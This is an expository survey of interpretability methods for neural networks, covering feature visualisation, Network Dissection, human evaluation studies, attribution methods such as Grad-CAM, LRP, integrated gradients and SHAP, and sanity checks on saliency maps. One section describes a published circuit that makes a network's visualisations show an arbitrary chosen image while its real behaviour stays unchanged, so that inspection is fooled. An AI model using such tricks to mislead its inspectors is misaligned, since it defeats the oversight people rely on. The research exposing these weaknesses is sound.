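DeepDream, published in 2015 by Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka at Google, made this kind of image popular. They began with a photograph instead of static and strengthened whatever a chosen layer already responded to, so that dogs' heads and eyes appeared in clouds. They also used generated images to check what a network had learned. Images of dumbbells came out with arms attached, which suggested that the network had not learned where the object ended.

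In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published "Feature Visualization", with images for neurons throughout GoogLeNet, Google's 2014 image classifier, also known as InceptionV1. They made several images for each neuron and optimised them to differ from one another, since a neuron may respond to more than one kind of thing. They also argued for using optimised images rather than photographs. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so the photographs that activate a neuron most can't show which of the two it responds to, but an optimised image containing only eyes could.

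### Matching neurons with words

Somebody still has to look at each picture and decide what it depicts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a score. They assembled a collection of images that people had labelled with more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, in most cases pixel by pixel. For each neuron they found the level that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, and called the pixels above that level active. They then measured how well the active region overlaps with each concept, over all the images together:

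IoU = (pixels both active and in the concept) / (pixels active or in the concept)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". Suppose a neuron is active over 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 500 pixels belong to both. The score is 500 / 2,000 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If only 100 pixels overlapped, the score would be 100 / 2,400, or just under 0.042, and the neuron would count as a lamp detector even though nine tenths of its active region was outside the lamps. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

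They also had people check the labels for a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, people agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of the 256 neurons, and accepted the automatic label for 71% of those 194. That is about 138 neurons, or just over half the layer. The same calculation for the first layer gives about 21 of 96. The method can only find concepts in its collection, which had few labels for the simple patterns that early neurons respond to.

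Bau and colleagues then asked whether single neurons are special. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues had found that the images that most excited single neurons and those that most excited random mixtures of neurons were equally easy to interpret. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the layer, replacing each neuron with a mixture of all 256. With only two neurons, a and b, the mixtures might be 0.8a + 0.6b and 0.8b − 0.6a. The next layer can undo the mixing exactly, so the network's outputs stay the same. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

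So training tends to align concepts with individual neurons more than chance would, although the network could be just as accurate without this alignment. This is good evidence that pictures of single neurons are worth making, but weaker evidence that one label per neuron is enough. The method keeps only the best-scoring concept for each neuron, which hides the fact that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

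### Testing the pictures on people

If a picture explains a neuron, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the neuron will respond to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with InceptionV1 neurons in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a neuron and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs also excited it strongly. The example images were either optimised using the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues or ordinary photographs, which the researchers had meant only as a baseline.

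The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimised images, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs they were right 92% of the time, and were faster and more confident. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger, with 72% right for optimised images and 91% for photographs. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't, and participants did not do significantly better on neurons that the researchers had picked for their clear images than on random ones.

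One might object that photographs had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answered that the point is to explain how networks behave on natural images. That seems right for most purposes, but optimised images may still be better for separating causes from things that merely accompany them, which is the use Olah and his co-authors recommended.

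Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that claim directly. They took a photograph that strongly excited a neuron and made two copies, each with a square patch in a different place. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy excited the neuron more. Someone who knew, for example, that the neuron responded to eyes rather than whole faces would have a clear advantage.

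The 323 online workers who took part were right 67% of the time with optimised images and 66% to 67% with other kinds of example, including ordinary photographs. With no examples they were right 60% of the time, presumably because covering the main object in a photograph often affects the neuron's response. So examples helped a little, but optimised images had no special advantage over the other kinds in identifying causes.

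These experiments used only one network, which was already old. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 neurons, using the same task as Borowski's group. People scored about 80% for every network when the examples were photographs. Optimised images helped less for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs were slightly harder.

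This need not contradict Bau and colleagues, who found more concept detectors in deeper networks. They counted the different concepts detected in a whole layer, and a layer with more neurons can have more detectors. When they tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the count went up. The 2023 experiment averaged over individual neurons, so a wider layer had no advantage.

The 80% also depends on an easy test, in which one photograph excited the neuron about as much as any photograph could and the other about as little. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used less extreme photographs, such as one that excited the neuron more than about 99% of images would. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with optimised images it fell almost to chance. People had learned to recognise the images that excite a neuron most, but not much about how it responds to other images.

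The researchers estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons this way would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) later introduced an automatic score that correlates well with the human results.

### The Mona Lisa in the network

An optimised image might also be wrong in a way that no participant could notice. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved this by building a network whose pictures had nothing to do with its normal behaviour. They started with InceptionV1 and two of its output neurons, F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to doughnuts. They trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for a natural image and 0 for anything that turns up during activation maximisation. This was easy, because the process begins with static and ends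 with an artificial-looking picture. Then they wired in three more neurons. With k as a large number, the circuit works like this:

```
B = ReLU(D − k·E)
C = ReLU(F + k·E − k)
A = B + C
```

For a natural image, E is 1, so B is 0, C equals F, and the new neuron A responds to feathers. During visualisation, E is 0, so C is 0, B equals D, and gradient ascent on A produces a picture of a doughnut. The researchers could make the network's visualisations show a picture of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa, by replacing D with a neuron designed around it. Altering every neuron in the last layer this way lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, ResNet-50, they used a different trick to give all 512 neurons of one layer almost the same picture, with no change in accuracy.

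A company could use such a circuit to hide something from a regulator, but nobody expects to find one in an ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. If the optimised image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same neurons in each layer as photographs of cats do. In about the first two thirds of the layers, the neuron activity for the optimised image and for photographs of cats was no more similar than the activity for photographs of cats and for photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The mismatch continued into layers whose neurons respond to parts of objects, so it went beyond the harmless differences expected in early layers, where an optimised image can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. The test covered only one network and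 one way of making the images, so images made by a better method might pass it.

Their mathematical argument is more general. Someone who knows which possible inputs activate a neuron most and least, and its activation for each, can guess that its activation for any other input is halfway between the two. That guess will be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, including trained ones, no method of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller maximum error. It can't even guarantee a correct answer to whether the activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum.

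Two neurons can have identical pictures and still respond differently to the same input. Suppose each neuron takes two inputs between 0 and 1, and one computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ while the other computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both have their highest activation, 1, at (1, 1) and their lowest, 0, at (0, 0), so the pictures of their best and worst inputs are the same. But for the input (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Fixing the norm of the input, as Erhan and colleagues did, would distinguish these two neurons, because each one's best input would then be proportional to its weights. It would not solve the problem for nonlinear neurons, which include nearly all the ones that people want to visualise.

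The input that activates a neuron most strongly can also look unlike anything that activates it in practice. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random static. The single most probable image of static is the average one, a plain grey square, so activation maximisation may produce that square even though real static almost never looks like it. Leavitt and Morcos warn that a striking picture can make people feel they understand a neuron whether or not the picture is faithful.

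The theorem is about guarantees, and a method can be useful without one. People in Borowski's experiment who saw only optimised images were right 82% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend visualisation for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They also recommend always using it together with real examples, although a network's maker can manipulate those too.

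### Pictures for newer networks

Even the method of collecting top images is harder to use with vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in early layers often respond to a few patches of an image, sometimes only one, so looking at the whole image explains very little. It therefore displays only the top patches. Its features come from a sparse autoencoder rather than from single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active items from a large dictionary. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to features of this kind, using random transformations and penalties on pixel values and total variation, so the method has changed little in a decade.

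Researchers still disagree about how to keep the images realistic. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed penalties may introduce their own biases, and that newer methods that steer an image generator with a written prompt lose information by turning an image into words. It proposes EnergyDPS, a method meant to avoid both problems. More natural images might well excite the same neurons as photographs do, and so pass the test that InceptionV1's pictures failed. But however realistic the images are, the theorem still applies if they show only the extremes of what a neuron responds to.

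## Which parts of an input produced a decision?

Knowing what excites a neuron rarely explains a single decision, such as why a network called one photograph a cat. To explain a decision, researchers usually compute an attribution, which scores each part of the input for its contribution to one output. For an image, they draw the scores over it as a heat map, also called a saliency map. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and two of them can give very different scores for the same decision, even when both are computed correctly, because "contribution" can mean the effect of changing a pixel slightly, the effect of removing it, or its share of the output.

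### Gradients

In a linear model, a large weight means that a small change in that input has a large effect. A deep network isn't linear, but very close to any given image it behaves almost as if it were. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore used the gradient at that image in place of the weights:

wᵢ = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

Here S(x) is the network's score for a class, before it turns its scores into probabilities, and xᵢ is one colour value of one pixel. Backpropagation computes all these gradients in a single pass. Each pixel has three colour values, so the map shows the largest absolute gradient of the three. A tiny change to a bright pixel would alter the score a lot.

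The maps were good enough to find objects. In the 2013 ImageNet contest, Simonyan and his co-authors used them to draw boxes around objects, although their network had learned only from class labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was not trained on class labels alone.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues produced sharper pictures with guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). Guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network each differ from the plain gradient only in how they pass the signal back through a ReLU. Simonyan and colleagues had already shown this for the deconvolutional network.

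| Method | The signal passes back through a ReLU if |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the neuron's total was positive |
| Deconvolutional network | the returning signal is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive |

For y = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) with inputs of 3 and 1, the gradients are 1 and −1, because raising x₂ lowers y. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, so it gives 1 and 0. The resulting picture is cleaner because it omits the evidence against the answer, but it no longer shows the true gradient.

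### A separate map for each class

Guided backpropagation has another weakness. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, its map for "cat" looks almost the same as its map for "dog". Class activation mapping, or CAM, avoids this by using the last convolutional layer, where each neuron has a map of how active it is at each position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that add up each of these maps and compute the class score directly from the totals. The score is then a sum over positions as well as a sum over neurons:

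S = Σₖ wₖ Σₚ Aₖ(p) = Σₚ M(p), where M(p) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(p)

Aₖ(p) is the activation of neuron k at position p, wₖ is that neuron's weight for the class, and M is the heat map. Suppose an image has only three positions, and the layer has one neuron for fur and one for wheels.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur (weight for "cat": 2) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Wheels (weight for "cat": −1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
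| Map for "cat" | −2 | 6 | 2 |

The values in the map add up to 6, the score for "cat". Each class has its own weights, and therefore its own map. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part, and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

CAM works only on networks with this design. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers of existing networks and retrain them, which usually cost one or two percentage points of accuracy. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, needs no retraining. It replaces the weight wₖ with the average gradient of the score over the Z positions in the neuron's map:

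αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)
L(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(p))

On a network built for CAM, the two sets of weights are the same apart from a constant factor. The ReLU keeps only the positions that favour the class, so the map in the example becomes 0, 6, 2. In practice the map is often only 14 by 14, so each square covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph. A map this coarse can show where the cat is but not whether its stripes mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues added detail by multiplying the map by the guided backpropagation map.

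Averaging the gradients can also lose information. If increasing a neuron's activation on the left of the image would raise the score, and increasing it on the right would lower the score equally, the gradients average to zero and the neuron contributes nothing to the map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes a variant, HiResCAM, that avoids the problem by not averaging.

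### Dividing up the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the output itself among the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the network's output, which they call its relevance, and pass it back one layer at a time without changing the total. In their basic rule, neuron k gives neuron i in the layer before it

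Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k, and aᵢwᵢₖ, the activation of neuron i multiplied by its weight, is what neuron i contributed to k's total. If k has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1, for a total of 3, they receive relevances of 6 × 4/3 = 8 and 6 × (−1/3) = −2. Unlike a Grad-CAM map, the result can include evidence against the answer. In a handwritten 2, for example, the lower part counted in favour of "6", but the arc at the top counted against it.

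Relevance can be distributed in many ways that keep the total constant. Bach and colleagues give a bad example, which distributes it in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. All the scores then have the same sign as the output, so none can show evidence against it. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy.

The basic rule also fails when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 4 and −3.9, their sum is 0.1, and the rule splits a relevance of 6 into scores of 240 and −234. The usual remedy, the ε-rule, adds a constant ε to the size of the sum. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used ε = 1 in the last layer of its networks. With that value, the scores in this example shrink to about 21.8 and −21.3, but they add up to about 0.5 instead of 6, so most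 of the relevance is lost.

### When the gradient is zero

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate a basic problem with gradients using a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The gradient can be 0 even for an input that produced the output, a problem researchers call saturation. For example, a function with a single input, x, might rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 1. Raising x to 2 from a baseline of 0, which represents the absence of any signal, changes the output from 0 to 1, and only x can be responsible. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0 because the function is flat there. An image network may behave the same way when a photograph contains more than enough evidence for its class.

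Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1/2 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

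A computer approximates the integral from the gradient at a number of points. With five steps in this example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at two of them, which gives a score of 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error below 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in the output, and using more steps if they don't.

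### Removing inputs

The most direct way to find out whether part of an input matters is to remove it and see what happens. Zeiler and Fergus also used their grey square for this, recording the classifier's output for each position of the square. The score of an input i is

f(x) − f(x without i)

One method removes each input in turn and scores it by how much the output changes. This needs no access to the weights, but it can miss inputs that duplicate each other's effect. Suppose a bank's network outputs 1, meaning rejection, for anyone with a low income or an unpaid debt. If an applicant has both, removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so both score 0, as if neither had contributed to the rejection.

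Shapley values solve this by considering every order in which the inputs could arrive. Lloyd Shapley invented them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. Each input gets the average change in the output when it joins the inputs already present:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than i, d is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the inputs are added in random order. The rejected applicant's two inputs can be added in two orders. If the low income is added first, it changes the output from 0 to 1, and adding the debt then changes nothing. If the debt is added first, it makes that change instead, and the low income changes nothing. Each therefore gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

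The first bank's example does not show that Shapley values are right and single removals wrong. A second bank's network rejects only people who have both problems, a logical AND.

| Rule | Remove one from the pair | Add one to neither | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| AND | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The applicant could get the loan at the second bank by solving either problem, whereas solving only one at the first bank would not change the decision. Removing one problem at a time distinguishes these cases. Shapley values do not, because they divide responsibility for the decision between the problems. An applicant deciding what to do next needs the results of the removals, including the removal of both problems at once.

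LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, removes random combinations of inputs, runs the network on each altered version, and fits a linear model to the outputs. The model's coefficients are the scores. LIME chooses the linear model g that minimises

Σ_z π(z) [f(x_z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Each z is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of the input are present, and x_z is the corresponding altered input. The weight π(z) is larger for altered inputs close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models. The method finds the simple model that best imitates the network near this input.

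The answer depends on how we choose to define "near". In the OR example, if all four possible versions of the applicant have equal weight and there is no penalty, both coefficients are 1/2. If the version with neither problem has almost no weight, both coefficients fall to nearly 0, because the output is 1 in the other three versions.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, applies Shapley values to models of all kinds. One version, KernelSHAP, uses LIME's procedure without the penalty and with a particular weight for a version that keeps s of the d inputs:

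π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s inputs out of d. With these weights and every combination included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For ten inputs, a version that keeps one has 70 times the weight of a version that keeps five. The formula divides by zero when all or none of the inputs are present, so KernelSHAP requires the linear model to match the network in those two cases.

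### What the axioms demand

We have no correct scores to compare an attribution with. Sundararajan and his co-authors found that they could not tell by experiment whether a bad attribution came from the method or the network. They therefore argued from axioms, properties that any reasonable score should have, as Shapley had done for games.

| Axiom | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output between baseline and input |
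| Sensitivity | If changing one input alone changes the output, that input gets a score other than zero |
| Null player | An input that never affects the output gets zero |
| Symmetry | Two inputs with the same role and the same values get equal scores |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores |

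Plain gradients fail sensitivity in the saturation example. Removing one input at a time fails completeness in the OR example, where the scores add up to 0 but the output changed by 1. Linearity is the least obvious requirement. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) suggests that it is desirable when several models vote with different weights.

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a game's winnings satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom. His argument can be illustrated with the OR example, where the function equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for inputs of 0 or 1. Only x₁ matters in the first term, so it gets 1 and x₂, a null player, gets 0. In the second term, x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 0 for the same reason. The two inputs are symmetrical in the third term, so each gets half of −1. By linearity, each input's total is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Shapley showed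 that every game can be split in this way into parts that the other three axioms determine how to divide.

Integrated gradients also satisfy these four axioms, in the form that suits continuous inputs, yet the two methods can disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller, so integrated gradients assign 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each, since neither input can raise the output while the other stays at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Their uniqueness theorem covers only methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, and shows that the straight line is the only such path that always respects symmetry.

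Implementation invariance is where LRP runs into trouble. Here are two networks from the same paper:

```
f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))
```

The networks f and g always give the same output, which is 1 for the input (3, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The basic LRP rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f, but 2 and −1 for g, because g subtracts 1 at a different point. Sarpong and Commey say that LRP's standard rules have implementation invariance on certain architectures, but this pair shows that the basic rule doesn't have it in general.

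Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for any two networks that produce the same output for every input. Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants to explain. The scores can show which inputs the output depends on, but not how the network computes it, so in that respect both methods still treat the network as a black box. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that scores without this property may carry information about the architecture.

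### Baselines, missing inputs and samples

A heat map is seldom shown with its baseline, though a different baseline could have produced a different map. For f = x₁x₂ and an input of (1, 1), integrated gradients give x₁ and x₂ scores of 1/2 each when the baseline is (0, 0). When the baseline is (1, 0), only x₂ differs from the input, so the scores are 0 and 1. Both pairs of scores are correct, but each explains the change from its own baseline to the input.

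For images, Sundararajan and his co-authors used a black picture as the baseline. But the formula multiplies by the difference between a pixel and its baseline, so a black pixel always gets a score of zero, even if it belongs to a black cat that the network recognised by its colour. Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline avoids this, as does averaging the results over many baselines from the training data. Neither method is neutral, since blurring measures the effect of detail and averaging measures the effect of differing from typical pictures.

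Removal methods require a similar choice, because most networks can't run with an input missing and something has to replace it. The interventional approach uses values from other examples, whether or not they fit the remaining inputs, while the conditional approach uses only values that fit. The two approaches can give different answers even about whether the network uses an input at all.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. The network outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. For the input (1, 1), it outputs 1, which is 1/2 above its average. The interventional approach attributes all of this difference to x₁ and gives x₂ 0. On the conditional approach, each input gets 1/4, because knowing either one is enough to know the other. The null-player axiom doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the function v rather than to the network, and adding x₂ to the known inputs can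 change the conditional v.

This matters for a lender whose network ignores ethnicity but uses postcodes, which may be correlated with it. The conditional approach can give ethnicity a nonzero score, while the interventional approach gives it zero. Dominik Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional approach for nearly all purposes, because the conditional one confuses association with cause. Kjersti Aas and colleagues object that the interventional approach tests the network on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0, where the network's output may be meaningless. The interventional approach seems better for finding out what the network itself uses, provided that the network's output on such combinations is sensible.

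Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every set of inputs. With 20 inputs there are about a million sets, and the calculation is rarely feasible with more, except for decision trees, which have a faster exact method. Otherwise, programs estimate the values from a random sample of sets, or of orders in which the inputs are added. Sampling adds random error, so two runs on the same decision may rank inputs with close scores differently. With random orders, halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

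Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, also warn that equally accurate models trained on the same data can produce very different SHAP and LIME rankings. The models may really rely on different inputs, as in Breiman's Rashomon effect, so the differences aren't necessarily a fault in the methods.

### The tag on the horse photographs

Heat maps have exposed faults that did not show up in accuracy figures. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was an older kind based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small patches of a picture. Both recognised horses well, but the LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network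 and the lower left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in that corner naming their source, and nobody had noticed it.

The researchers then tested the idea by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" response but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's output from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the heat map, which mainly helped the researchers choose what to edit. It also helped that the tag was well away from the horse, unlike the grass beside Pomerleau's road.

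The deep network also relied on an irrelevant feature, the borders that the researchers had added to make pictures square. For aeroplanes, these borders were usually filled with plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use them as a sign of an aeroplane. Filling the borders differently strongly affected the output. People who inspected heat maps for all 20 classes had missed this. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with a program that sorts many heat maps into groups, each of which may correspond to a different strategy. For the older classifier's horses, the program found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide ones.

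Integrated gradients have revealed faults too. In a network that predicted the activity of drug molecules, several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This happened because a flaw in the architecture prevented the network from properly combining information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### Attribution in language models

In a language model the inputs are tokens, and the output is usually the score of one possible next token. Someone with the model's weights can apply integrated gradients to the list of numbers that represents each token and add up the results. The usual baseline is a list of zeros, which corresponds to no real token. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers. In their translation network, the German "morgen" got most of its score from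 the English "morning". Someone who can only use a company's interface has to remove or replace parts of the prompt, as LIME and SHAP do. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, so removing whole sentences is more practical.

Long answers cause a difficulty that image classifiers don't have, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. If the word "Paris" in a question leads the model to write "France", a later token may get most of its score from "France", so "Paris" may seem unimportant. A method that keeps the written answer fixed will miss this indirect influence. If the method lets the model write a new answer instead, it has to compare two different texts.

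Transformers also compute attention weights, which set how much information each token takes from the others. These weights alone are not enough to attribute a result to particular tokens, because each token's contribution also depends on the value its weight multiplies. Suppose a token gives 90% of its attention to a token whose value is 0 and 10% to one whose value is 10. The result is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, all of which comes from the token with the smaller weight. If both values were 3, the result would be 3 however the attention was divided.

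Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace made a similar argument in 2019, after finding that they could often change a trained network's attention weights drastically with almost no effect on its predictions. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that attention can be one plausible explanation without being the only one, and that the alternative weights matter only if a trained model could plausibly have produced them. Both sides worked mainly with older networks that had a single attention layer. The case for reading the weights directly is weaker in a transformer, which has many attention layers with other processing between them. Sawant and Krejčí conclude that attention shows where information may flow, but not always what the information is or whether the output depends on it.

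Sarpong and Commey, whose survey mostly covers work up to 2024, name two methods as standard for transformers. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all L layers:

rollout = ∏ (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I)/2, for l = 1 to L

A⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of attention weights in layer l, and I stands for the information that each token keeps from its own list. Suppose that in both layers of a small model, token 1 gives 80% of its attention to token 2 and the rest to itself, while token 2 attends only to itself. After one layer, token 1 has a rollout score of 0.4 for token 2, and after two layers the score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. Rollout accounts for indirect routes but leaves out the values that the weights multiply. The other method extends LRP to transformers, passing the score back through the ordinary layers of neurons as well as through attention.

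## Do heat maps describe the model truthfully?

Researchers check heat maps indirectly because there is no correct map to compare them with. They scramble the network and see whether the map changes, delete the highlighted pixels and see whether accuracy falls, or ask people to use the map to predict the network's answers. Several popular methods have failed at least one of these tests, though the tests also have faults.

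### Scrambling the network

If a heat map depends on what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The researchers replaced its trained weights with random ones in 17 stages, starting nearest the output, until no trained weights were left. After each stage they recomputed the map for the same picture and compared it with the original. In a second version they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

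They also shuffled the labels on images of handwritten digits, so that a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new digits, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
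| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays almost the same | Map changes but still covers most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |

Guided Grad-CAM, the product of a Grad-CAM map and a guided backpropagation map, also stayed the same when the weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues found that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces strikingly similar pictures.

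Integrated gradients are more misleading. A bird's outline was still visible in the map after several stages of scrambling, but the signed scores lost nearly all correlation with the original ones as soon as the top layers were random. The outline comes from the photograph, because pixels that match the baseline always score zero. If the image is a white digit on black, a black baseline gives the background a score of zero and usually leaves the digit visible, whatever the network's weights are. Anyone who looks only at the size of the scores will see a digit and may conclude that the network found it.

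*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such results to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation does in a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. A filter, or set of weights, w is active on an image patch y if w·y is above zero. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters that raise the class score. The filters are random, but the active ones all point at least slightly in the direction of the patch.

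Take patches of two pixels, with brightness measured from mid-grey, and the four filters (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The patch (1, 1) activates the first two, which add up to (1, 1). The patch (1, −1) activates the first and the last, which add up to (1, −1). Both times the sum is the patch itself, although nobody trained the filters. With many random filters, the same thing happens on average:

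E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

E stands for the average, c is the standard deviation of the random weights, and 1(w·y > 0) is 1 for active filters and 0 for the rest. Positive and negative weights cancel in directions at right angles to y, but only the positive ones remain along y, so the result is a scaled copy of the patch. Putting all the patches together gives back the photograph, whichever class is chosen. The plain gradient also includes the active filters that lower the score, with a minus sign. A random network has about as many of these as filters that raise the score, so the copies cancel and leave noise.

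The small patches matter too, because reproducing a large patch takes far more random filters than reproducing a small one. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, 256 filters covering 7 by 7 pixels were enough to produce a recognisable cat, whereas a network with 4,096 hidden neurons that each took in the whole picture produced only noise.

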